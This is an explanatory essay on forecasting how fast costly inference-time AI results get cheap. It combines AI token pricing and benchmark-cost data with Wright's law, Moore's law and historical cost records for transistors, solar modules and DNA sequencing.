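# Forecasting how fast expensive inference-time AI capabilities become cheap and widespread

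## What does it mean for an AI capability to start out expensive?

An AI capability starts out expensive when the first system to show it needs a great deal of computing power for every task. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and then produce text, computer code or commands for other software in response to requests. The developer pays for training before release and can spread that cost over all later users. The computing power a trained model uses to answer, called inference-time compute, is a new expense with each question. For years developers improved their models mainly by spending more on training. Since OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, they have also spent more on each answer, which researchers call inference scaling.

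Some AI results that rely on heavy computation at inference time have cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per task. How long such results stay too expensive for most people matters in deciding how thoroughly to test a model for dangerous abilities and when to release it. Estimating that time requires first knowing what the money pays for.

### Tokens, effort and repeated attempts

Language models read and write in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Providers charge by the token, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The cost of a task is the number of input and output tokens, each multiplied by its price, summed over every attempt.

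A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the customer pays for that text too. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, shows a sample bill of 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of them for reasoning. Harder problems can take tens of thousands of tokens. At the Fable price, the sample bill would be about 5 cents, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning would cost $2.

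Customers can adjust how many tokens a model uses for reasoning, for its written reply and for operating other software. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation describes five settings, from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that on a programming job, a model at higher effort reads more files, checks more of its work and gets further through the job before it comes back to the user. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 reaches most of its gain in capability at "high", the middle setting, and that "max" costs more than the setting just below it, "often for only a small gain".

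Another method, repeated sampling, is to run the same model on the same problem many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, ten independent attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give better than 99%. The method works best where answers are easy to check, for instance by running a program against its tests. Bradley Brown and colleagues tested it on real software bugs in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). Several attempts by a cheap model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed more bugs for less money than one attempt by either of two stronger models. On competitive programming problems, however, the larger of two Llama models was almost always more economical.

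Without a checker, one can take a majority vote among the answers, but accuracy stops improving after fewer samples than it would with a checker. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives a small worked example in which a vote among 4 samples from a small model reached 80% accuracy and a vote among 8 reached 84%, matching a larger model. A vote among 16 reached 83%, at twice the cost of 8.

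### Scores on a logarithmic cost axis

Repeated sampling also shows why better scores get expensive so quickly. Suppose a test has three equal groups of problems, which a model solves once in 10, once in 100 and once in 1,000 attempts. A 50% chance of solving a problem takes about 7 attempts in the easiest group, 69 in the middle group and 693 in the hardest. Each group adds the same number of points to the score but costs about ten times as much to reach as the one before.

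Experiments show roughly this pattern. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) tested two small open models on arithmetic problems of adjustable difficulty and found that their overall score rose almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. But *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) concludes that no universal formula yet covers the different ways of spending compute on an answer, because the gains also depend on how hard the problems are and how accurately answers are checked.

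Developers usually present such results on a chart with the score on the vertical axis and the cost on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where the step from $1 to $10 is as wide as the step from $10 to $100. The philosopher Toby Ord warned in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) that readers were misjudging these charts. A straight rising line means that each equal gain in score multiplies the cost by the same factor, even though the line looks like steady progress.

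OpenAI's chart for o1 is the standard example. It plotted the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against inference-time compute, with no numbers on the compute axis. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reads the chart as showing that about 100 times more compute raised the score from around 20% to around 80%. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points, and every further ten points takes slightly more than twice the compute. If the 20% score cost $1 a problem, 50% would cost $10 and 80% would cost $100.

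The line cannot stay straight for ever, since no score can pass 100%. Over a wide enough range of spending the points form an S-curve, and the straight stretch lies roughly between 20% and 80%. Ord also pointed out that the o1 chart looks much like the charts for plain repeated sampling, so its shape alone cannot show that o1 does anything cleverer. (Ord's guess was that it does.)

Comparisons between models need the same caution. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that humans find easy, only months after its predecessor, o1, had reached 32%. Many people took this as a leap, but Ord objected that the best o3 run had cost about $3,000 a puzzle, against $3 for a person, and that nobody had run the two models at the same level of spending. The two scores may therefore lie on the same curve of performance against cost, or on two different curves.

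Real improvement would appear as a curve of score against cost that climbs more steeply, levels off at a higher score, or lies further to the left. Ord values the leftward shift least, since it only divides an exponential cost by a constant. But it matters most for when a capability becomes affordable, because it lowers the cost of every score that models have already reached. Ord interpreted the change from o1-preview to o1 as a leftward shift of about threefold.

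### Records get dearer while old scores get cheaper

The cost of reaching any particular score falls over time. Meanwhile, developers spend more per task to reach scores that no model has reached before, so the cost of the best available score can rise during the same months. People often confuse these two trends.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both movements between April 2024 and November 2025 on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, covering PhD-level science questions, competition mathematics and software bugs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. The cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, though this range is rough because only five to seven models on each benchmark held the record. The cost of matching a fixed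 score fell about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put that fall at 13-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction with arithmetic. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper, but the next improvement in the score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times what the old one did. In the invented figures below, reaching a fixed score gets 10 times cheaper each year, while each new record costs 5 times as much as the last.

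| Score | Cost per task, year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the record in year 0) | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| 65% (the record in year 1) | not yet reached | $50 | $5 |
| 80% (the record in year 2) | not yet reached | not yet reached | $250 |

A company that always buys the best model would see its cost per task rise from $10 to $50 to $250, while one content with a score of 50% would see its cost fall to $0.10.

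The share of progress in scores that comes from higher spending varies by benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues found that holding cost constant roughly halved the rate of improvement on the science questions. On the mathematics and software benchmarks, record scores improved only 14% and 12% faster, respectively, than cost-adjusted scores.

Researchers disagree about whether record results will keep getting more expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord examined the main method for training reasoning models, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for successes. Ord estimated that developers need about 10,000 times more of this training to get the gain that 100 times more inference provides, and concluded that most further gains from the method will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens, and so higher running costs. Epoch AI replied that the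 estimate rests on a few points from a chart without numbers on its axis. It also argued that the high cost of any given capability is temporary: at the faster end of the measured declines, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. The two positions are largely compatible, because the cost of matching an existing record can fall even if each new record is more expensive to set.

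### What counts as cheap

A falling cost makes a capability cheap only by comparison with some threshold, and at least three are in use.

One point of comparison is the wage of a person who could do the task. An employer has a financial reason to use an AI system that costs less. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimates the cost of AI agents per hour of human work replaced, using tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete. A human engineer cost $120 an hour. The agents ranged from $0.40 an hour at their most economical to $350 for o3 on the longest tasks within its range. The saving could disappear on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120, as much as the engineer, on two-hour tasks. These figures may well be too high, because Ord divided a spending limit by the length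 of the task, and a typical success may use much less than the limit. The prices for OpenAI's models were also estimates. On the other hand, the agents failed half the time at these task lengths, and somebody has to notice the failures and pay for another attempt.

Another threshold is an ordinary user's budget. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025), a blog post on the economics of AI, quotes the writer Ethan Ding's rule of thumb that consumers will not pay more than $20 a month. On that budget, someone who asks a hundred questions a month can spend 20 cents on each, which buys 5,000 output tokens at the Fable 5.2 price. A consumer's budget can be far below the wages a task saves. A $50 task that saves a day of an engineer's time is a bargain for the employer from the start, but it would use up two and a half months of a consumer's subscription.

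The last threshold is free or downloadable access. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the only costs of using it are machines and electricity. No provider can monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work that put open-weight models a few months to a year behind the best models.

### Calculating the lag

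The lag is the time from a capability's first demonstration until it reaches a stated price or form of access. If the cost falls by the same factor every year, the lag follows from three numbers: C0, the cost at the first demonstration; C1, the threshold; and g, the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C0 divided by g to the power t. Setting that equal to C1 and solving for the time gives

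T = ln(C0/C1) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a capability that costs $1,000 a task at first, a threshold of $10 and a tenfold fall each year. The ratio C0/C1 is 100, and T = ln(100)/ln(10) = 2 years. If the cost fell only threefold a year, the same capability would take about 4.2 years.

The forecast depends on the logarithm of the starting cost, so an error in that cost shifts the date relatively little. If costs fall tenfold a year, a first cost twice as high as estimated adds under four months, and a threshold ten times lower adds one year. An error in the rate matters more because it affects every year of the forecast. Ord used the same calculation for o3. A 1,000-fold cost gap between the model and a human worker, shrinking by an assumed factor of 4 a year, would close in about five years. The organisation behind the benchmark later raised its cost estimate for o3 tenfold,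 as Ord (2025) reported, which adds about twenty months at the same rate.

The formula assumes that costs fall at a constant rate. If they fall quickly at first and more slowly later, a forecast based on the early rate will underestimate how long the decline takes. The formula also needs a price for C1, which downloadable access does not have. For that threshold, forecasters have to count the months between the first demonstration and the first open-weight model that performs as well.

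## What do transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing teach about forecasting costs?

The formula for the lag assumes that a cost falls by the same factor every year. Engineers and economists have made that assumption about other technologies for decades, and we can check it against the price records they collected. It worked well on average, and its errors grew fairly regularly with time. For DNA sequencing, though, it would have been off by a factor of more than 100.

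### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane in a given factory falls as a power of the number already built. In symbols,

C = C1 × Z^(−b)

where Z is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, C1 is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how strongly cost responds to production. Every doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The percentage fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%: when the first aeroplane costs $100,000, the second costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the eighth about $51,000. Wright went on to run American aircraft production during the Second World War. Government negotiators often used the law then to predict manufacturers' costs, according to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020),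 in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*

Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that do its computing, would double every two years. In its general form it applies to the cost of any technology:

C(t) = C0 × e^(−μt)

Here C0 is the cost at the start, t is the time in years and μ is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the cost. The yearly factor g in the formula for the lag is e^μ. When costs decline slowly, μ is close to the fraction by which they fall each year (a μ of 0.10 means about 9.5% a year), but when they decline fast, μ is noticeably larger than that fraction (a μ of 0.50 means 39% a year).

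Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls only as people make more of it, so the decline stops if production stops. Under Moore's law, the cost falls over time regardless of how much people make.

### Why the data rarely tell them apart

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws become the same when cumulative production grows at a steady rate. Suppose that Z grows as Z0 × e^(rt). The time elapsed is then t = ln(Z/Z0)/r, and substituting this into Moore's law gives

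C = C0 × (Z/Z0)^(−μ/r)

which is Wright's law with b = μ/r. Someone who knows only the history of such a product cannot say whether time or production brought its cost down, and both laws give the same forecast for as long as production keeps growing at the same rate.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues measured μ, r and b separately for 51 products, including chips, chemicals, energy technologies and beer (*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, 2017). If Sahal was right, the measured b should equal μ/r.

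| Technology | μ (yearly fall in log cost) | r (yearly growth in log cumulative production) | μ/r | b, measured directly | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |

The match is close for the first three but looser for wind turbines, whose production grew in bursts and so did not meet Sahal's condition of steady growth.

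Such bursts have little effect on cumulative production, because one year adds only a small part of the running total. For methanol, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 8 percentage points for production but only 0.4 points for cumulative production. When cumulative production grows this smoothly, it is almost impossible to separate its effect on costs from the effect of time.

The ratio μ/r also explains some odd learning rates. In the same dataset, milk has a b of about 2.6, or a learning rate of 83%, which is far above that of transistors even though dairy farming did not improve faster than chipmaking. Cumulative milk production grew by only 0.7% a year, so it would take about a century to double, and a century of slow improvement adds up to a large fall in cost per doubling. A learning rate therefore can't be used to predict how soon a product will get cheap unless one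 also knows how fast production is growing.

Moore's law and Wright's law will give different forecasts once growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible slower growth. They consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.

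### How far wrong should a forecast be?

The equations so far leave no room for surprises. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, added them. In their version of Moore's law the logarithm of the cost, y, changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) − μ + n(t)

The constant term, −μ, is the drift. The shocks n(t) average zero, and their standard deviation, K, is the yearly volatility. If K is 0.15, the cost in a typical year ends up within roughly 15% of what drift alone would give.

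A random walk with drift treats each shock to costs as permanent, so the forecaster starts from the latest observed log cost and subtracts the estimated average yearly decline, or drift, for each year ahead. The older practice was to fit a straight line through all past log costs and forecast along it, which assumes that a cost above the line will return to it.

Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks will arrive during the τ years between the forecast and its target date. Each has variance K², and because the variances of independent shocks add up, together they contribute K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the drift by averaging m past yearly changes, and that average contains the accidents of those years. An average of m independent shocks has variance K²/m. The forecast repeats the mistake in every one of the τ years, so the error is τ times as large and its variance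 τ² times as large, or K²τ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two contributions add:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The square root of this is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of the cost, which corresponds to a factor in the cost itself. For example, if K is 0.15, about the value for solar modules, and the forecast is for 10 years ahead, then 33 yearly changes of data give a standard deviation of 0.54, so the true cost should lie within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast about two times in three. With only 5 yearly changes, the standard deviation is 0.82 and the factor is 2.3. The shocks and the uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the variance when τ equals m, meaning the forecast covers as many years as the data. Beyond that point, the uncertainty about the drift contributes more, and its contribution grows faster.

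Real costs were less predictable than this. Shocks tend to come in runs, so a year of unusually fast decline is more likely to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond ignored these runs, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as those they observed. They got a good match by carrying over 63% of each year's shock into the next year's change. They also found that technologies that improve quickly are harder to forecast. As a rough fit, K was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost, which gives about 0.10 for a technology with a μ of 0.1 and 0.40 for one with a μ of 0.5. AI costs have been falling much faster than in either example.

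### What the hindcasts found

A hindcast is a forecast made from the data up to some past year and then compared with what happened. Farmer and Lafond made hindcasts for 53 technologies from every possible starting year, using only six years of data each time and looking up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula, corrected for runs of shocks, implies. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, though for horizons up to 11 years this bias was too small to distinguish from chance. Using more past data consistently reduced the errors, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they tried.

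*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on economies of scale from annual production did worse at short horizons. Formulas that combined two explanations were disappointing. One that used both time and cumulative production fitted the past well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. When two quantities rise together, it is hard to separate their effects, so small accidents in the data can determine how much of the cost change the formula attributes to each. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

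Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with the random-walk method and again found a near tie, with Wright's law slightly ahead. In the vast majority of cases, forecasts from the two laws were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. The test gave Wright's law an advantage because its forecasts used the actual figures for later production. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, and any error in that prediction would affect the cost forecast. For forecasts that assume things go on as before, Lafond and colleagues recommend Moore's law because it is simpler and almost as accurate.

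Both teams relied on cost records gathered by earlier researchers, who had reason to prefer technologies that were getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. The hindcasts therefore measure how well one can forecast technologies whose costs were already falling, and they don't show how to recognise a technology whose costs will never fall. Failing to recognise one can lead to large forecasting errors. Nuclear electricity in the United States generally became two or three times more expensive after the 1950s, and for several decades expert forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three.

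The trend itself may also change. Several breaks in trend appear in Farmer and Lafond's data, but they argue that these are not large or common enough to make forecasting unworkable in general. Their claim is about an average over dozens of technologies, so it may not hold for the one a forecaster cares about.

### Transistors

Transistors are close to an ideal case for forecasting costs, because the yearly fall varied so little that extrapolating it would have been roughly right for decades. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years, halving roughly every 17 months, with a K of 0.24. The cost of DRAM fell by 36% a year, and the cost of hard disk storage fell by 44% a year over 20 years.

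The constant rate is only an approximation. Farmer and Lafond cite studies of computing over longer periods that found improvement sped up over time, and conclude that Moore's law may hold reasonably well only for spans of about 50 years or less. Extrapolating the early rate of improvement in computers would have produced forecasts that were too pessimistic.

A more recent forecaster would have made the opposite mistake. During the 2010s the cost per transistor began to fall more slowly, as each new generation of chips needed more manufacturing steps and more expensive factories. If, for illustration, the yearly fall slowed from 39% to 20%, a forecast at the old rate would be too low by a factor of 16 after ten years. With 37 yearly changes as data and a K of 0.24, the formula puts two standard deviations at a factor of 5.5, or about 10 after the correction for runs of shocks. An error of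 16 would lie outside both ranges, because the formula allows for error in estimating the drift but not for a change in the drift itself.

The forecaster also would not have noticed the slowdown right away. The assumed slowdown reduces the yearly fall in log cost by 0.28, not much more than a typical yearly shock. The average shortfall takes about three years of data to reach twice its standard error, and longer if shocks tend to persist from one year to the next.

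The product being priced can also change over time. Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate transistors engineers once wired in by hand. Television sets, also in these datasets, improved enormously while researchers kept tracking the price of one set. Farmer and Lafond think better units would have made their forecasts more accurate. For AI, a fixed benchmark score is meant to keep the unit the same over time.

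### Solar modules

Solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, powering the Vanguard I satellite. In 1956, a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, a fall of about 2,330-fold. Since 1980 the price of solar panels, or modules, has dropped by around 10% a year. Lafond and colleagues put their learning rate at 23%, and an earlier review of many studies found an average of about 20%.

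The price of solar power rose in the years before 2009, interrupting its long decline. Nagy and colleagues attribute the rise to higher material costs and other effects. In a random walk, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last costs in the chosen window. A forecaster at the time who used only the years of rising prices would therefore have predicted further rises, while one who used three decades of data would have predicted a continued decline, starting from the unusually high current price.

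Nagy and colleagues used the older method and fitted a line through the data from 1977 to 2009, so their forecast began with a sharp drop in the first year as the price returned to the line. They expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (0.4 to 11 cents). Industry experts at the time also thought the price rise was temporary, and they were right.

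In 2015, Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by roughly 10% a year from their 2013 level, with about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correction for runs of shocks, that chance would have been about 1%. Their median forecast for 2023 works out at $0.30 a watt in 2013 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer report an actual price of $0.26 in 2020 dollars for that year, so prices fell a little faster than the median forecast. The result was well within the margin of error, partly because the price rise of the 2000s had increased the measured volatility and so widened the margin.

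Besides the module, the cost of a solar installation consists of inverters, mounting, labour and permits, which by 2023 came to as much as 3.5 times the price of the module. These other costs have fallen by 12% a year, about as fast as module prices. For wind power, the equivalent costs have not fallen in almost three decades, while turbines have become 4% cheaper a year.

If one part of a cost shrinks and the other stays constant, the total falls more and more slowly toward the constant part. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind electricity will cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually settle near $35. Someone who extrapolated the past decline in wind power's total cost would miss this floor, because it shows up only when the two parts are separated.

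### DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked its sequencing centres' spending and used it to estimate the cost of sequencing one human-sized genome. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, reproduces the full series, which starts at $95.3 million in September 2001 and ends at $525 in May 2022.

For the first six years, the cost of sequencing a genome fell much as transistor costs had, by about 35% a year, to $7.1 million in October 2007. The centres then replaced their machines, which read DNA one stretch at a time in thin glass tubes, with "second-generation" instruments that read huge numbers of short fragments at once. The figures reflect the new instruments from January 2008. By October 2008 a genome cost $342,502, a 21-fold fall in one year, and by October 2011 it cost $7,743.

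The fast decline ended there. The cost was $5,901 in April 2012 and $5,731 in October 2014. It rose in between, and Bob Grant's *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* reported this as the first rise on record. Between April and July 2015 the cost fell by about two-thirds, from $4,211 to $1,363, as new high-throughput machines came into use. It then stayed near that level for more than three years.

The figures below apply the constant-rate method to the NHGRI series from two starting points, each time looking four years ahead.

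| Date of forecast | Data used | Target date | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Since September 2001 | October 2011 | $1.3 million | $7,743 | 170 times too high |
| October 2011 | Since October 2007 | October 2015 | $8 | $1,245 | 150 times too low |
| October 2011 | Since September 2001 | October 2015 | $185 | $1,245 | 7 times too low |

A forecaster in 2007 would have had no hint of what was coming, because the past volatility of one method cannot reveal that another will replace it. The six yearly changes up to then give a K of about 0.18, and from these the formula puts one standard deviation of forecast error at a factor of 1.6. The actual error was about 11 standard deviations.

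In 2011, the NHGRI's estimate of the cost of sequencing a genome was $7,743, after four years in which it had fallen 5.5-fold a year. A forecast that assumed this pace would continue would have put the $1,000 genome 1.2 years away. The estimate first fell below $1,000 in February 2019, more than seven years later.

The whole ten-year record would have given a better forecast. It contains both the slow period and the break, so it gives a moderate rate of decline and a K of 0.86. One standard deviation at four years is a factor of almost 8, and the actual error of about 7 falls within it. A forecast that uncertain is not very useful for planning, but it reflects how unpredictable the cost was. DNA sequencing had by far the highest volatility of the 53 technologies Farmer and Lafond studied.

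Some of the 2008 break comes from a change in what NHGRI counted. From that January, the estimate refers to "re-sequencing", in which scientists use the known human genome as a guide for ordering the fragments of a new one. This takes less data than sequencing a species for the first time. The new machines' short fragments must cover the genome 30 times over, compared with 6 times for the old machines. NHGRI adjusted for this difference, but no standard measure of accuracy yet existed for the new machines. The change of definition cannot account for a fall of several hundredfold, but it makes the dollar figures before and after the break less comparable than they appear.

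NHGRI's estimate also leaves out some costs. It covers labour, chemicals, machines and initial data processing, but not quality control, the development of better methods or most of the later analysis, including finding and interpreting variants. A hospital diagnosing a patient would have needed all of that, so it could have learned little about its own bill from a forecast of the $525 figure.

Scientists sometimes found cheaper methods before the price of sequencing fell. The International HapMap Project, which mapped common genetic differences between people, needed samples from more than 250 people when sequencing that many genomes might have cost $2.5 billion. The researchers instead sequenced selected parts of the genome, then looked for the variants they found there in a larger number of samples.

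### Does production cause the fall in cost?

The hindcasts show that cost and cumulative production move together, but not that making more of something lowers its cost. The policy use of Wright's law depends on that causal claim. If it holds, a government can pay for early production to bring costs down until the industry no longer needs support. Climate economists build this mechanism into their models.

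They would also move together if the influence ran the other way. When a product gets cheaper people buy more of it, so production rises because the cost fell. The economist William Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned of this problem, and a version of Nordhaus's model makes it easy to see. Let cost fall through experience at rate b and also by an amount a each year for unrelated reasons, such as better materials from another industry. Let demand grow by d a year of its own accord, and by a further ε per cent for every 1% fall in price. With everything growing steadily, a researcher who compares cost with cumulative production will measure

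apparent b = (a + bd) / (d + aε)

If experience has no effect on cost (b = 0), and a and d are both 0.10 and ε is 1, the apparent b is still 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, or a learning rate of 29%. Any money spent on extra production to bring the cost down would be wasted, even though the estimate appears to make a strong case for subsidies.

The causes of the statistical pattern matter little for a forecast of what happens without intervention, because the pattern will continue as long as its causes persist. But they matter to anyone who plans to change production, because the forecast then depends on which part of the pattern production causes.

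Researchers can seldom separate the effects of cumulative production and time on cost using ordinary data, for the reason Sahal gave. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer therefore studied American arms production during the Second World War, when output did not follow a smooth exponential and price did not drive demand. Military needs determined what the government ordered, and a wartime review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output rose sharply and later fell, so cumulative production did not grow steadily over time.

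One of their examples is an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling more or less continuously. That fits a law in which labour per car depends on accumulated experience rather than the current scale of production.

The full study used monthly labour records for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late costs for 523 military products; and price indices for eight branches of the War Department. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer concluded that experience and a general trend over time had each caused about half of the fall in costs. If the same split held for solar modules, a policy that doubled production would lower their cost by about 12%. The rest of the 23% fall that usually accompanies a doubling would come only over the years a doubling normally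 takes.

This wartime result may not apply to solar panels or anything else. Even within the study, the effect of experience varied a great deal between products. The measured effect also includes anything that tends to grow with production, such as research spending, so it does not show that workers learned on the job. Other research on wartime production partly conflicts with the study. An early study of Liberty cargo ships attributed their falling labour costs to learning, but a later one with better data found that most of the gain came from additional machinery. At the Boeing plant that made the B-17 bomber, productivity stopped improving when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with Ford's armoured car.

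In some industries, costs have risen with experience. A speaker at a US National Academies workshop gave the Lockheed TriStar airliner and American and French nuclear reactors as examples. A government that had subsidised reactors expecting a 20% learning rate would have bought more of them at a higher price each. The same speaker said that solar costs in Japan barely changed during basic research and fell quickly only after large sums went into applied research.

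## How fast has the cost of reaching a fixed AI score fallen?

Developers replace their language models every few months, so researchers track the cost of a fixed result instead of the price of any one model. They choose a benchmark and a score, then find the cost of the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date. The yearly fall in this cost is g in the formula for the lag.

Published estimates of g for AI range from about 3 to 900. Most of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers priced, which years they covered, and how recently models had first reached the score.

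### Measuring one score

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published an early measurement and its data in March 2025. One of their benchmarks was GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023. The team went through later models in order of release and listed each one that scored at least 33% and cost less than every earlier model that had reached that score.

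| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Its score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The prices blend input and output tokens in a ratio of three to one. The team then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price, which gave a 40-fold fall each year.

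Actual prices fell in steps. The cheapest price fell by a factor of 12 in one week, between the releases of Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku, and hardly moved over the final seven months. The random-walk method, which uses only the first and last prices, gives a 26-fold fall per year. In December 2024 the fitted line was at 8 cents but the cheapest model cost 12 cents, so a forecast that extended the line would have started a third too low.

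Scores have a margin of error too. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, both ran 33 of the same evaluations on GPQA Diamond, and their scores differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku only just reached GPT-4's score. If it had scored 32%, it would have missed the list, and the lowest price would have stayed at $6 for another six weeks, until a second Mistral model came out at $1.20.

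Nearly all of these studies measure cost by the prices customers pay, so selling at a loss lowers the measured cost just as using better chips does.

### Thirteen-fold a year

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost per question on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023 the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter on average. At that rate, the cost falls to about 8% of its starting level in a year, a 13-fold drop.

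The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on games (7- to 10-fold a year) and by 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year), according to Roodman and Bye, who summarised the work. At these rates, a capability that starts at $1,000 a task would take about 19 to 28 months to fall to $10.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 750-fold drop. That amount would buy ten output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2.

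Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, used the same pair of prices to illustrate the trend, but the fall between them was much faster than average. Roodman and Bye put it at 725-fold, which over six quarters is a factor of three each quarter, or about 80-fold a year. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have dropped only 47-fold, to about 0.6 cents a question.

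Costs fell much less evenly on other benchmarks. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A forecaster extrapolating from the flat stretch would have missed the drop, as would one extrapolating DNA sequencing costs in 2007.

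The recent pace may also be faster than the average. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, uses Artificial Analysis's measured cost per task to estimate that a given level of ability cost about one-thirtieth as much as a year earlier.

### Comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given AI score fell faster than the costs of four other technologies had. Their multiples for how much faster it fell match ratios of the yearly fall in log cost, so they can also be converted to halving times. A cost that falls 13-fold a year halves every 3.2 months.

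| Technology | Period | AI's rate as a multiple | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | Over two decades | 4 | About 13 months |
| Computing | 1940 to 2001 | 6 | About 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991 to 2024 | 18 | About 5 years |
| Electricity | The century to 1973 | 54 | About 15 years |

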